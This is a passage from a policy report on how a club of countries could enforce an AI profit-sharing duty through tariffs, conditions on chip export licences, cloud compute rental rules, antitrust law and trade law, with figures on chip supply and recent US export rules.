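Other powers remain, but each has limits. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits a general import charge of up to 15% for 150 days, unless Congress extends it. Trump used it as soon as he lost the case. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the 1974 act lets the US trade representative respond to foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce, after an investigation that can take up to a year. The trade representative has already used it to threaten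 tariffs over digital services taxes, and an AI sharing charge would be a natural next target. The ruling might therefore give a club some months to negotiate, but little lasting protection.

The same limits would apply if the United States joined the club and wanted to charge a foreign developer. Section 301 allows fees on a country's services as well as duties on its goods, so it could in principle cover AI sold over the internet. But it deals with the conduct of foreign governments, so the trade representative would have to argue that another country acts unreasonably by not requiring its developer to share. That would be an odd argument while the United States has no such duty itself. A lasting charge would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

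A president might find it easier to ban a foreign model than to charge for it. The emergency law still allows the president to prohibit transactions in response to an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, although a developer's refusal to share its profits does not seem to be one. The law also exempts the exchange of information. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and the maker of a chatbot could make the same argument.

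## How would conditions on chip supply work?

A charge on sales raises no money until a developer has something valuable to sell, but developers need chips years earlier. Governments already decide which foreign buyers can get the best chips, and a club could make the sharing duty a condition of approval.

### Where a club could cut supply

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, points out that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make essential memory chips and manufacturing equipment. The table lists the main chokepoints in the supply chain. The shares are rough and mostly date from 2025, but TSMC's is O'Keefe's figure from 2024.

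| Stage | Main suppliers | Rough share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 80% by value |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, with SK Hynix above half |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
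| Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 90% |

Nvidia sells to developers and cloud companies, so a licence for its chips can name the company that will use them. ASML is much further from the developer, so a Dutch licence condition would have to make TSMC pass the sharing duty on to Nvidia, and Nvidia pass it on to its customers.

The United States can skip these steps because its foreign direct product rules extend American licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad. The version Congress wrote for Iran, in the U.S. Code, illustrates how they work. It covers a foreign-made item if the item, or the main equipment in the plant that made it, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. The foreign company generally needs an American licence to sell such an item if it knows the item is going to Iran, or into certain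 equipment made in or bound for Iran.

The version for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide. If TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan using American equipment and a distributor ships it to Malaysia, the sale can require a US license even though the chip never enters the United States. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, added similar rules for some chipmaking equipment, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

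Using these powers against allies could backfire. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands might respond to harsh American controls by refusing further cooperation, or even loosening their own restrictions on China. A club without the United States would have to rely on its members' ordinary export licences, which have no comparable reach over goods made elsewhere.

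### What the United States has asked for in return for chips

The most systematic attempt to attach conditions to chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred from buying. The rest faced limits that their governments could raise by negotiation.

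According to the Carnegie Endowment, a company in this middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. In return, Washington wanted these governments to adopt American technology standards and protections. Cloud companies that wanted to exceed the limits had to meet strict security and reporting rules, and American ones also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

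Nobody found out how many governments would have signed, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated its own deal. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), it accepted American security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei. It also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

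*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, the UAE's government and approved companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind two of the UAE firms involved had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company. Whatever the motive, such an exemption would be a mistake for a sharing club, because the club could not make a licence conditional on sharing if the buyer did not need one.

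Nvidia has had to pay the US government for permission to sell some of its chips to China. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let the company sell its H20 chip there if the government received 15% of the revenue. In December he offered to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share, with similar terms for other American chipmakers.

Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the administration turned the second offer into law. One rule lets officials approve H200 sales to China case by case, provided that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. A separate proclamation puts a 25% tariff on these chips when they arrive from Taiwan, but exempts nearly all that will stay in the United States. Chips bound for China must therefore pass through the United States, where they are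 subject to the tariff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) has since put the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000, or about 26%. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

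EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", although Legis1 reports that a July hearing confirmed that some H200s had begun shipping. If the companies delivered all 879,000 chips at $30,000 each, a 25% charge would raise about $6.6 billion. That is a lot for a licence condition, but about a fortieth of what the Windfall Clause would collect from the firm in the earlier example.

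The administration also considered asking more of other governments. Fudan University describes a draft rule, leaked in March 2026, that would have applied worldwide. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could have qualified for an exemption. Larger buyers would have needed prior approval and might have had to disclose their customers and business plans. For one company to buy more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security guarantees, and the buyer's side would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

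Saif Khan, a former Biden official, complained that the government seemed to want bargaining power over allies rather than security. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and the administration withdrew it on 13 March, eight days after the leak.

The newest licence requirement is less demanding but covers more buyers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

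Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. They also need no export licence for chips they use in data centres in the United States. This is a serious gap, since the developer most likely to earn a windfall may well be American. To withhold chips from it, the club would need Taiwan or South Korea to refuse exports to a country they rely on for their defence. The new requirement does cover Indonesia and Brazil, whose roughly 500 million people a sharing scheme would presumably be trying to help.

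### Buyers accept conditions, but sharing is not among them

Buyers will accept demanding terms to get good chips. The UAE gave up Huawei equipment and pledged an enormous investment. Nvidia, as the seller, accepted the 25% charge. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, thinks Chinese buyers would almost certainly pay an extra 15% or 25% themselves rather than go without.

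But all the benefits went to the United States, as security, investment or revenue. None of these arrangements required anyone to share with the rest of the world. They may even make a sharing condition less likely, because a government that has learned it can get $1.4 trillion of investment at home gives up more by asking for payments to a global fund instead.

The terms also change quickly. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse H200 licences for China; they then began considering them case by case. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended some restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklist, then suspended the change for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension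 to 10 January 2027. A sharing duty might fall due 15 years after a developer bought the chips, so a club could not leave the terms to whoever ran the licensing office then.

Selling exceptions also weakens the case for controls. Chatham House argues in *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) that a 15% payment does not reduce a chip's security risk. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have restricted their own companies' sales to China at American urging, and they may reasonably doubt that the danger is serious if Washington will waive its controls for a fee.

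The same objection would apply to a sharing condition, because a promise to share profits does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to an outsider. The club should therefore attach the condition only to chips it would otherwise be willing to sell. Its members would also be most reluctant to refuse those sales.

### A model licence term

A club would do better with a standard term than with separate negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that American officials could handle dozens of custom deals and thousands of licensing decisions, and notes that they took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the UAE's G42. Chip sellers already have paperwork that could include such a term. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, American guidance tells them to vet their customers and obtain certificates about who will use the chips and for what,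 and statements about the data centre.

The following draft uses the Windfall Clause schedule. The other numbers are only suggestions.

1. The developer's ultimate parent company signs before any member licenses more than 10,000 advanced chips a year for use by its corporate group. If another company owns the data centre, that company signs too and agrees to cut off a developer in default.
2. Before the first shipment, the parent places 10% of its shares with a trustee in a member state, as security. It may not dilute them or move valuable technology out of the group without compensating the trust.
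3. Each year the parent reports the group's audited worldwide profit, where its licensed chips are, and any sale or transfer of a major AI model.
4. The parent owes a payment for any year in which the group's pre-tax profit exceeds 0.1% of world output, at the Windfall Clause rates. It may subtract what it has paid under a similar duty at home.
5. The money goes to an international fund that the licensing government does not control.
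6. If a payment is 60 days late, every member stops licensing chips, spare parts and related software to the whole group. After 120 days the fund takes the shares.
7. The duty continues for 20 years after the last licensed shipment. No member can waive it alone.

Suppose a developer in Singapore buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. A 25% charge would cost it $1 billion immediately, whether or not its models ever made money. Under the model term, it would pay nothing at first. If it later earned $300 billion in a year, it would owe about $1.8 billion, and if it earned 2% of world output, it would owe $258 billion.

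The Carnegie Endowment found a loophole in the Diffusion Rule. A buyer could have set up several shell companies and claimed the licence-free amount of chips for each. Counting chips across the whole corporate group closes this loophole.

The shares should make default expensive. If investors valued the developer at ten times its annual profits of $2.47 trillion, 10% of its stock would be worth about $2.5 trillion, or nearly ten years of payments. The fund might struggle to use that stock if the developer's government took the company's side, but even a fraction of its value would exceed the $64.5 billion in extra costs the developer had to face in the earlier example.

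Existing American law would give a supply cutoff some force. Companies that break export controls risk fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes when discussing the use of certain Huawei chips. Fudan University describes another rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone who knows of a violation involving a controlled item from taking part in transactions in that item. If missing a payment counted as a violation, a repair company or second-hand chip buyer that dealt with the defaulter could be liable.

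### Would American law permit it?

The U.S. Code allows the government to restrict exports that would add to another country's military power, and also where necessary to significantly further American foreign policy or to fulfil "declared international obligations". Foreign policy here includes protecting human rights and promoting democracy, but redistribution is not one of the purposes of the controls. A president could argue that spreading the gains from AI is also part of foreign policy, but in every precedent so far the government has at least claimed a security reason.

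The argument would be much stronger if the United States had first signed an agreement to share AI's gains and enforce that duty on others, because the licence term would then carry out an international obligation. One provision could still cause trouble because it allows the government to use its powers only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress listed, which include maintaining American technological leadership and keeping American firms competitive. A literal reading would rule out a great many existing controls, so a court probably would not insist on one.

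A court might not consider the question at all. Dong explains that Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review. Judges can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a specific and mandatory prohibition, but the purpose of "foreign policy" is too broad to provide one.

Under U.S. Code section 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong argues that this makes the revenue shares illegal, because the company is paying for the same thing whether the licensing office or customs collects the money. The Congressional Research Service finds the question debatable and knows of no court decision interpreting the ban.

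A payment under the model term looks less like a fee than 25% of the price does. The developer pays years after applying, and only if it succeeds, and the money never goes to the US government. But Congress did not limit the ban to fees paid to the government, and an opponent would argue that the developer is still paying for its licence, just later. The government would have a stronger reply if the term required developers to share computing time or access to models instead of money, although compliance would be harder to check.

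Dong also argues that the revenue shares are taxes, which only Congress can authorise. Sending the money to an international fund would avoid raising revenue for the Treasury, but the executive would still be compelling companies to pay for a public purpose. An act of Congress would solve this problem and could also remove the fee ban.

The last obstacle is the Constitution's Export Clause, which Congress could not remove. It forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any American state. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court has also applied the clause to charges closely connected with exporting, and struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports. The government can charge exporters a user fee, but the fee has to match the government services they use, and a percentage of the price does not.

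The Court has also upheld a tax on the entire net income of a company that mainly exported goods, which lends some support to a duty based on profits. But that tax applied to corporations generally, while the model term would apply only to developers that received exported chips. The safest design would be a law that imposed the same duty on every large AI developer in the United States and made licences available to foreign developers that accepted an equivalent duty. Such a law would also close the gap for American companies, though Congress would then have little need for conditions on chips to reach them.

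Dong notes that some court decisions suggest the clause protects only goods shipped from American soil, although the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The administration may therefore have weakened its constitutional position by routing H200s through the United States before export. A sharing club would have no tariff to collect and could let the chips go directly from Taiwan to the buyer.

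An illegal condition might survive if nobody challenges it in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the chipmakers have little reason to challenge the 25% charge, because the government could refuse the licences if it lost. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked for company records rather than an end to the arrangement. Dong lists many others who might be able to sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American states that lose tax revenue. A developer that needed chips might keep quiet until it had won, then challenge the duty to share just as the first large payment came due.

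### Smuggled chips, and chips already delivered

A developer that can buy smuggled chips has less reason to sign. In the earlier example, the developer had a 20% chance of winning with the club's chips and a 5% chance without them, and the largest share it would accept was 77.5%. If smuggling raised its chance without the club's chips to 10%, that maximum would fall to 52.5%.

Some smuggling appears to be large and well organised. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes the arrest of two businessmen in an investigation of a Houston-based ring that allegedly sent H200s and other advanced chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, which may have sent some of the chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts.

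Controls on chip sales to one country tend to move smuggling to another. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025, Carnegie predicted that new controls there would push smugglers towards India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. The November 2026 licence requirement covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, so officials now seem to share part of that concern.

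Inspectors are struggling to keep up. Legis1 reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress in July that his enforcement unit was overburdened, while seeking another $215 million. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to him in August about the difficulty of making chipmakers check their customers properly. Bills in Congress would require chips to verify their own location, which would help a club based on sharing as much as one based on security.

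A sharing condition should lead to less smuggling than a ban. Most buyers will never earn close to 0.1% of world output, so they could sign the model term, accept the paperwork and expect to owe nothing. The companies with the most reason to avoid the condition would be those that expected to earn that much. They would also need hundreds of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than a small shipment.

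The club could not take back chips it had already delivered, and it would be late to ask for promises about them. But American law still controls re-export and transfers within the buyer's country after delivery, so an owner may need permission to sell its chips to another local company. A club could make its consent to such transfers conditional on signing the sharing commitments.

A club could also threaten to withhold future shipments to get a promise covering chips it has already supplied. The Commerce Department has just tried this with data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster reports that the data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A club could give every developer with a large stock of its chips a few months to accept the sharing duty or lose new supplies. This would put little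 pressure on a developer that had stockpiled enough chips to finish the race, or one that could switch to Chinese-made chips.

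## How would conditions on renting computing power work?

When a developer rents computing power, the chips stay in the provider's data centre, and the provider can end the service whenever its contract or the law allows. A club could therefore enforce the sharing duty for as long as the developer needs to rent, whereas it cannot take back chips it has sold.

### Why renting gives a club more control than selling

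Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips and later stops making its sharing payments. If it bought the chips, it can keep using them for several more years, whereas it could lose access to all 100,000 in a day if it rented them. Renting would also let the club collect money as the developer uses the compute and change its terms whenever a rental contract comes up for renewal.

The developer could keep its model by copying the weights to another provider's machines before it defaulted, so the strength of the threat depends on how hard it is to find 100,000 chips elsewhere. That is very hard when compute is scarce, but much easier if large providers outside the club have spare capacity.

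Cutting off a developer would also cost the provider revenue. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 100,000 chips bring in about $2.2 billion a year. Some providers would also damage their own investments, because they own large stakes in the developers they serve, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. A club should therefore not leave the decision to the provider.

Some leading developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing internal. A government could make Google's data centres keep records on Google's own AI lab, but Google is unlikely to shut down that lab over an unpaid bill. A condition on new chips would probably work better for such companies.

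### What cloud providers could do

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules on their customers. Banks must identify customers and stop illegal transfers, and airlines must check passengers and refuse to board some. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for cloud providers. They designed the roles for safety regulation, and the right-hand column adapts them to a sharing duty.

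| Role | What the provider does | Use for a sharing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models and data centres against theft and attack | Makes it harder for a thief to run a copy of the model and owe nothing |
| Record keeping | Records how much compute each customer uses | Gives the fund a way to check the profits a developer reports |
| Verifying | Confirms who customers are and basic facts about their workloads | Establishes whether a large customer's parent company has signed |
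| Enforcing | Limits or ends service to customers that break the rules | Puts pressure on a developer that refuses to sign or pay |

The records could expose a developer that hides its income. If it reported $50 billion in revenue but rented $80 billion of compute to serve customers, it would be either losing a lot of money or booking sales through another company. The fund would then have reason to look more closely.

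Providers already have much of the information they would need. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to work out how much compute a customer has used, and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. The provider would not need to see the customer's code or data. These records would not show the customer's profits, so the fund would still need audited accounts.

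The United States began to build a system like this under a 2023 executive order, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since turned to chip licences to regulate rented compute.

### The American control on remote access

For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that exporters needed a licence to ship to China. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. The agency reaffirmed that position in 2014.

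The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also introduced the five-country licences, narrows the gap without treating rental itself as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

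Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the standard data-centre version of its H100. That figure relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the export rules do not count, so the relevant speed is about half as high:

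989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 chips

Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which implies almost the same rating, 15,800 per chip. Nvidia's newer B200s have a TPP of around 36,000, so only about 333 of them would reach the threshold.

This is a small amount of compute for a frontier developer. Renting 758 H100s at $2.50 an hour would cost about $17 million a year. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for training runs in the 2023 executive order. A low threshold may make sense for a security rule, but a sharing club has little reason to investigate customers this small. The model licence term's threshold of 10,000 chips would be about 158 million TPP if the chips were H100s.

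Several other parts of the rule would be useful to a club:

- Officials add up the compute in "linked data centres", which are sites connected so that they can share work and data as one system. An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a large cluster between buildings.
- The test looks at the customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.
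- The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought chips to serve local firms needs a licence if it later starts providing significant compute to a Chinese one, and so does a new owner of the chips.
- Existing services are not exempt, and their 90-day deadline to get a licence ends on 17 February 2027.

The rule is new, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute.

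### Adapting the rule to a sharing duty

A club could keep this structure but replace the headquarters test with a check on whether the customer's ultimate parent has accepted the sharing duty. The data centre could consult a public list of signatories. If it rented a large amount of compute to a developer that was not on the list, it would risk losing its supply of chips.

This would let the club influence data centres in countries that never joined, as long as those countries still wanted its chips. Member states would need a separate law to cover data centres on their own territory. The American rule applies to foreign data centres, and Wiley Rein does not think it entirely reverses the older position that cloud access is not an export.

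The club could also ask data centres for a written promise. According to JD Supra, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required some chip buyers to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a group of 18 countries, including by renting them out. For orders above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the US government would have had to receive the certificate before the chips left. In a sharing version, the buyer could promise not to rent more than a set amount of computing power to any developer that has not signed the sharing commitments.

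### How a developer might avoid the condition

A developer could split its work among providers. Because the American threshold applies to one data centre or one linked group, a developer could divide 100,000 H100s among 132 unconnected sites and potentially keep every site below it. Training a single model this way would be slow, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. Serving customers is much easier to divide because each copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips. Splitting is therefore a bigger problem for a sharing club than for a security agency, because much of any windfall would probably come from serving customers.

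The club could respond by adding up each corporate group's compute across all providers. Providers would have to report their largest customers to a public authority rather than to each other, because competitors that exchange customer lists directly could break competition law. The authority would keep the figures confidential.

A developer could also rent through a reseller or a company that hides its real owner. The American rule covers direct and indirect access, and requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Under American export law, a company that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as "knowing" it, so a data centre cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

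A separate company would be harder to deal with. A developer could own 30% of a local firm, let that firm rent the chips and train the model, and then buy the right to use it. Because the firm would have no parent company that refused to sign, a club would have to look at who receives the model and the profits as well as who owns the customer.

Heim and colleagues regard evasion as an unsolved technical problem, and warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same system. A customer that rents computing power can probably move more easily than one that has built its own data centre, because it has no buildings to leave behind.

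### When the US government cut off two models

A provider can quickly withdraw a system that it hosts. The June 2026 directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, because the company could not check users' nationality. The directive concerned finished AI models rather than rented chips, but in both cases customers use another company's machines.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. LBC reports that Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, said the same night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

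Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the weakness minor and said other public models could do the same things. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 came back 18 days after the shutdown. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

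The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. A sharing club could hardly use the same power, because a missed contribution has nothing to do with weapons.

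Providers' records should be much more useful for checking a sharing condition than for checking nationality. Few customers rent 10,000 chips, and the provider has usually negotiated a contract with each one. It may not know who ultimately owns these companies, but it can investigate a few dozen of them more easily than it can check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

A fast shutdown is of limited use to a sharing club because cutting off a large developer overnight would also cut off everyone who relied on its models, including the club's own hospitals and banks. An unpaid bill is not an emergency, so the club could give notice and act in stages. It could first refuse the developer new capacity, then stop it from training new models, and end service to existing users only as a last resort. Providers could probably do this because they can usually distinguish training from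 running a finished model.

### Can providers do this without a government?

Cloud providers could require customers to sign a sharing pledge without waiting for a law. An individual provider can usually choose its own customers, a principle the US Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), though the law is stricter for a company with monopoly power. But a provider that acted alone would lose customers to competitors that did not require the pledge. Providers would therefore want to agree not to serve developers that had not signed, but such an agreement would risk breaking competition law.

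The relevant US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply one of two main tests. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

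Courts can judge a joint refusal to deal under either the per se rule or the rule of reason. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that per se treatment usually requires the group to have market power or control something that a business needs to compete. A year later, in *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, it said that courts had generally reserved per se treatment for firms with market power that boycott customers or suppliers to keep them from dealing with a competitor.

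An agreement between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse compute to a developer that hasn't signed the commitments would therefore be legally risky. They control much of the world's rented compute, and each builds AI models or has invested in a company that does, so a judge could easily see the agreement as a way to weaken a competitor. Smaller providers with no stake in any developer would have a better chance under the rule of reason, but their refusal would matter less to the developer.

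A charitable purpose probably would not make the agreement legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dressmakers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found this illegal even if the copying was unlawful, partly because the dressmakers had set up a private system for making and enforcing rules. A group of cloud companies that punished developers for keeping their profits would look quite similar. Under the rule of reason, a court would ask about the effect on competition, so money for poor countries would not count in the providers' favour. A developer that sued and won could recover three times its losses.

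Providers might try to avoid an agreement among themselves by each signing a separate contract with the international fund. This works only if they decide separately. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors, and each could see that the others had received them. The distributors accepted substantially the same terms, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired.

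### European law and the proposed exemptions

The equivalent European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, apply it to the Windfall Clause itself and find little risk of a violation, because a developer that signs a contract with a charitable trust has made no agreement with a competitor. The risk comes from an "agreement to agree", in which developers promise one another that they will all sign. Such a promise could be illegal if it led them to limit sales to stay below the windfall threshold, but Hua and Belfield think a regulator would struggle to prove this. Developers are less likely to limit sales if each rate applies only to profits above its threshold.

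A joint refusal by providers would be legally riskier than the pledge. The European Commission generally treats collective boycotts as restrictions "by object", so it does not have to prove that they harmed competition. As Hua and Belfield note, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or $50 billion for a provider with sales of $500 billion.

Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that improve production or promote progress, but consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. "Consumers" normally means the customers that the agreement affects. A sharing pledge would send most of its money to other people, many of them outside Europe, so the providers would have trouble meeting this condition.

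A treaty could help them. According to the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, Article 101 is unlikely to prohibit an agreement whose only aim is to ensure that companies comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty. The guidelines give the example of a ban on child labour that a signatory state has not fully enforced. If the club's treaty set out exactly what each developer owed, providers might be able to agree to refuse developers that did not pay. Such an agreement would be harder to justify for a developer whose home country had not joined the treaty.

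Most proposals to relax American antitrust law for AI are about safety. Felstead discusses several:

- Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and lets participants limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes most agreements that restrict how a member supplies its products, so it would not protect a boycott.
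- A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, would let companies exchange information and help one another to prevent serious risks from advanced models.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety research. Private companies could still sue.
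- Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular agreement.

Only the last of these would help providers much in enforcing a sharing pledge, and the department would probably discourage them. Congress could write a new exemption for sharing, but a legal requirement to refuse service would work better. Felstead notes that developers would not break antitrust law by pausing their work because a law required it, and the same reasoning should protect a provider that cuts off a customer because the law requires it. A requirement would also bind providers that would rather keep the customer. Cloud companies can lobby together for such a requirement, since American antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government jointly.

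## Does international trade law allow it?

A law that required cloud companies to refuse service would protect them from competition suits, but other governments could complain that the law broke trade rules. Most of those rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China, India, Taiwan and every EU country.

### States that have not joined the treaty

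Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A club of countries therefore could not use a treaty to make China, or a developer in China, owe it money. Its members could only agree on what they would sell, buy and tax. An access condition works around the consent rule because the outsider remains free to refuse but loses access if it does.

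Customary international law, which applies to all states, mostly allows this kind of pressure. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a US trade embargo against Nicaragua did not unlawfully interfere in Nicaragua's affairs, and that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. An agreement signed under such pressure would probably be valid. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by threatening force, but the governments that drafted it did not extend this rule to economic pressure and instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

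However, the United States had promised Nicaragua open trade in a 1956 treaty, and the court found that the embargo broke that promise. A club's members would have a similar problem because they have made many promises to outsiders in the WTO agreements, and a new treaty among themselves would not cancel them. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, notes that under WTO guidance, members should justify trade restrictions under WTO rules even when another treaty requires them, and names the Montreal Protocol as an example. No government brought a WTO case against the Protocol's trade bans, probably because nearly every country joined it, whereas a sharing club would have many outsiders for years.

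### Chips and other goods

Chips and chipmaking machines are goods, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers them. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Article I requires a member to give any trade advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods from, or bound for, every other member.
- Article III forbids a member to tax or regulate imports less favourably than like domestic goods.
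- Article XI bans prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports, including restrictions that work through licences. It does not ban duties, taxes or other charges.

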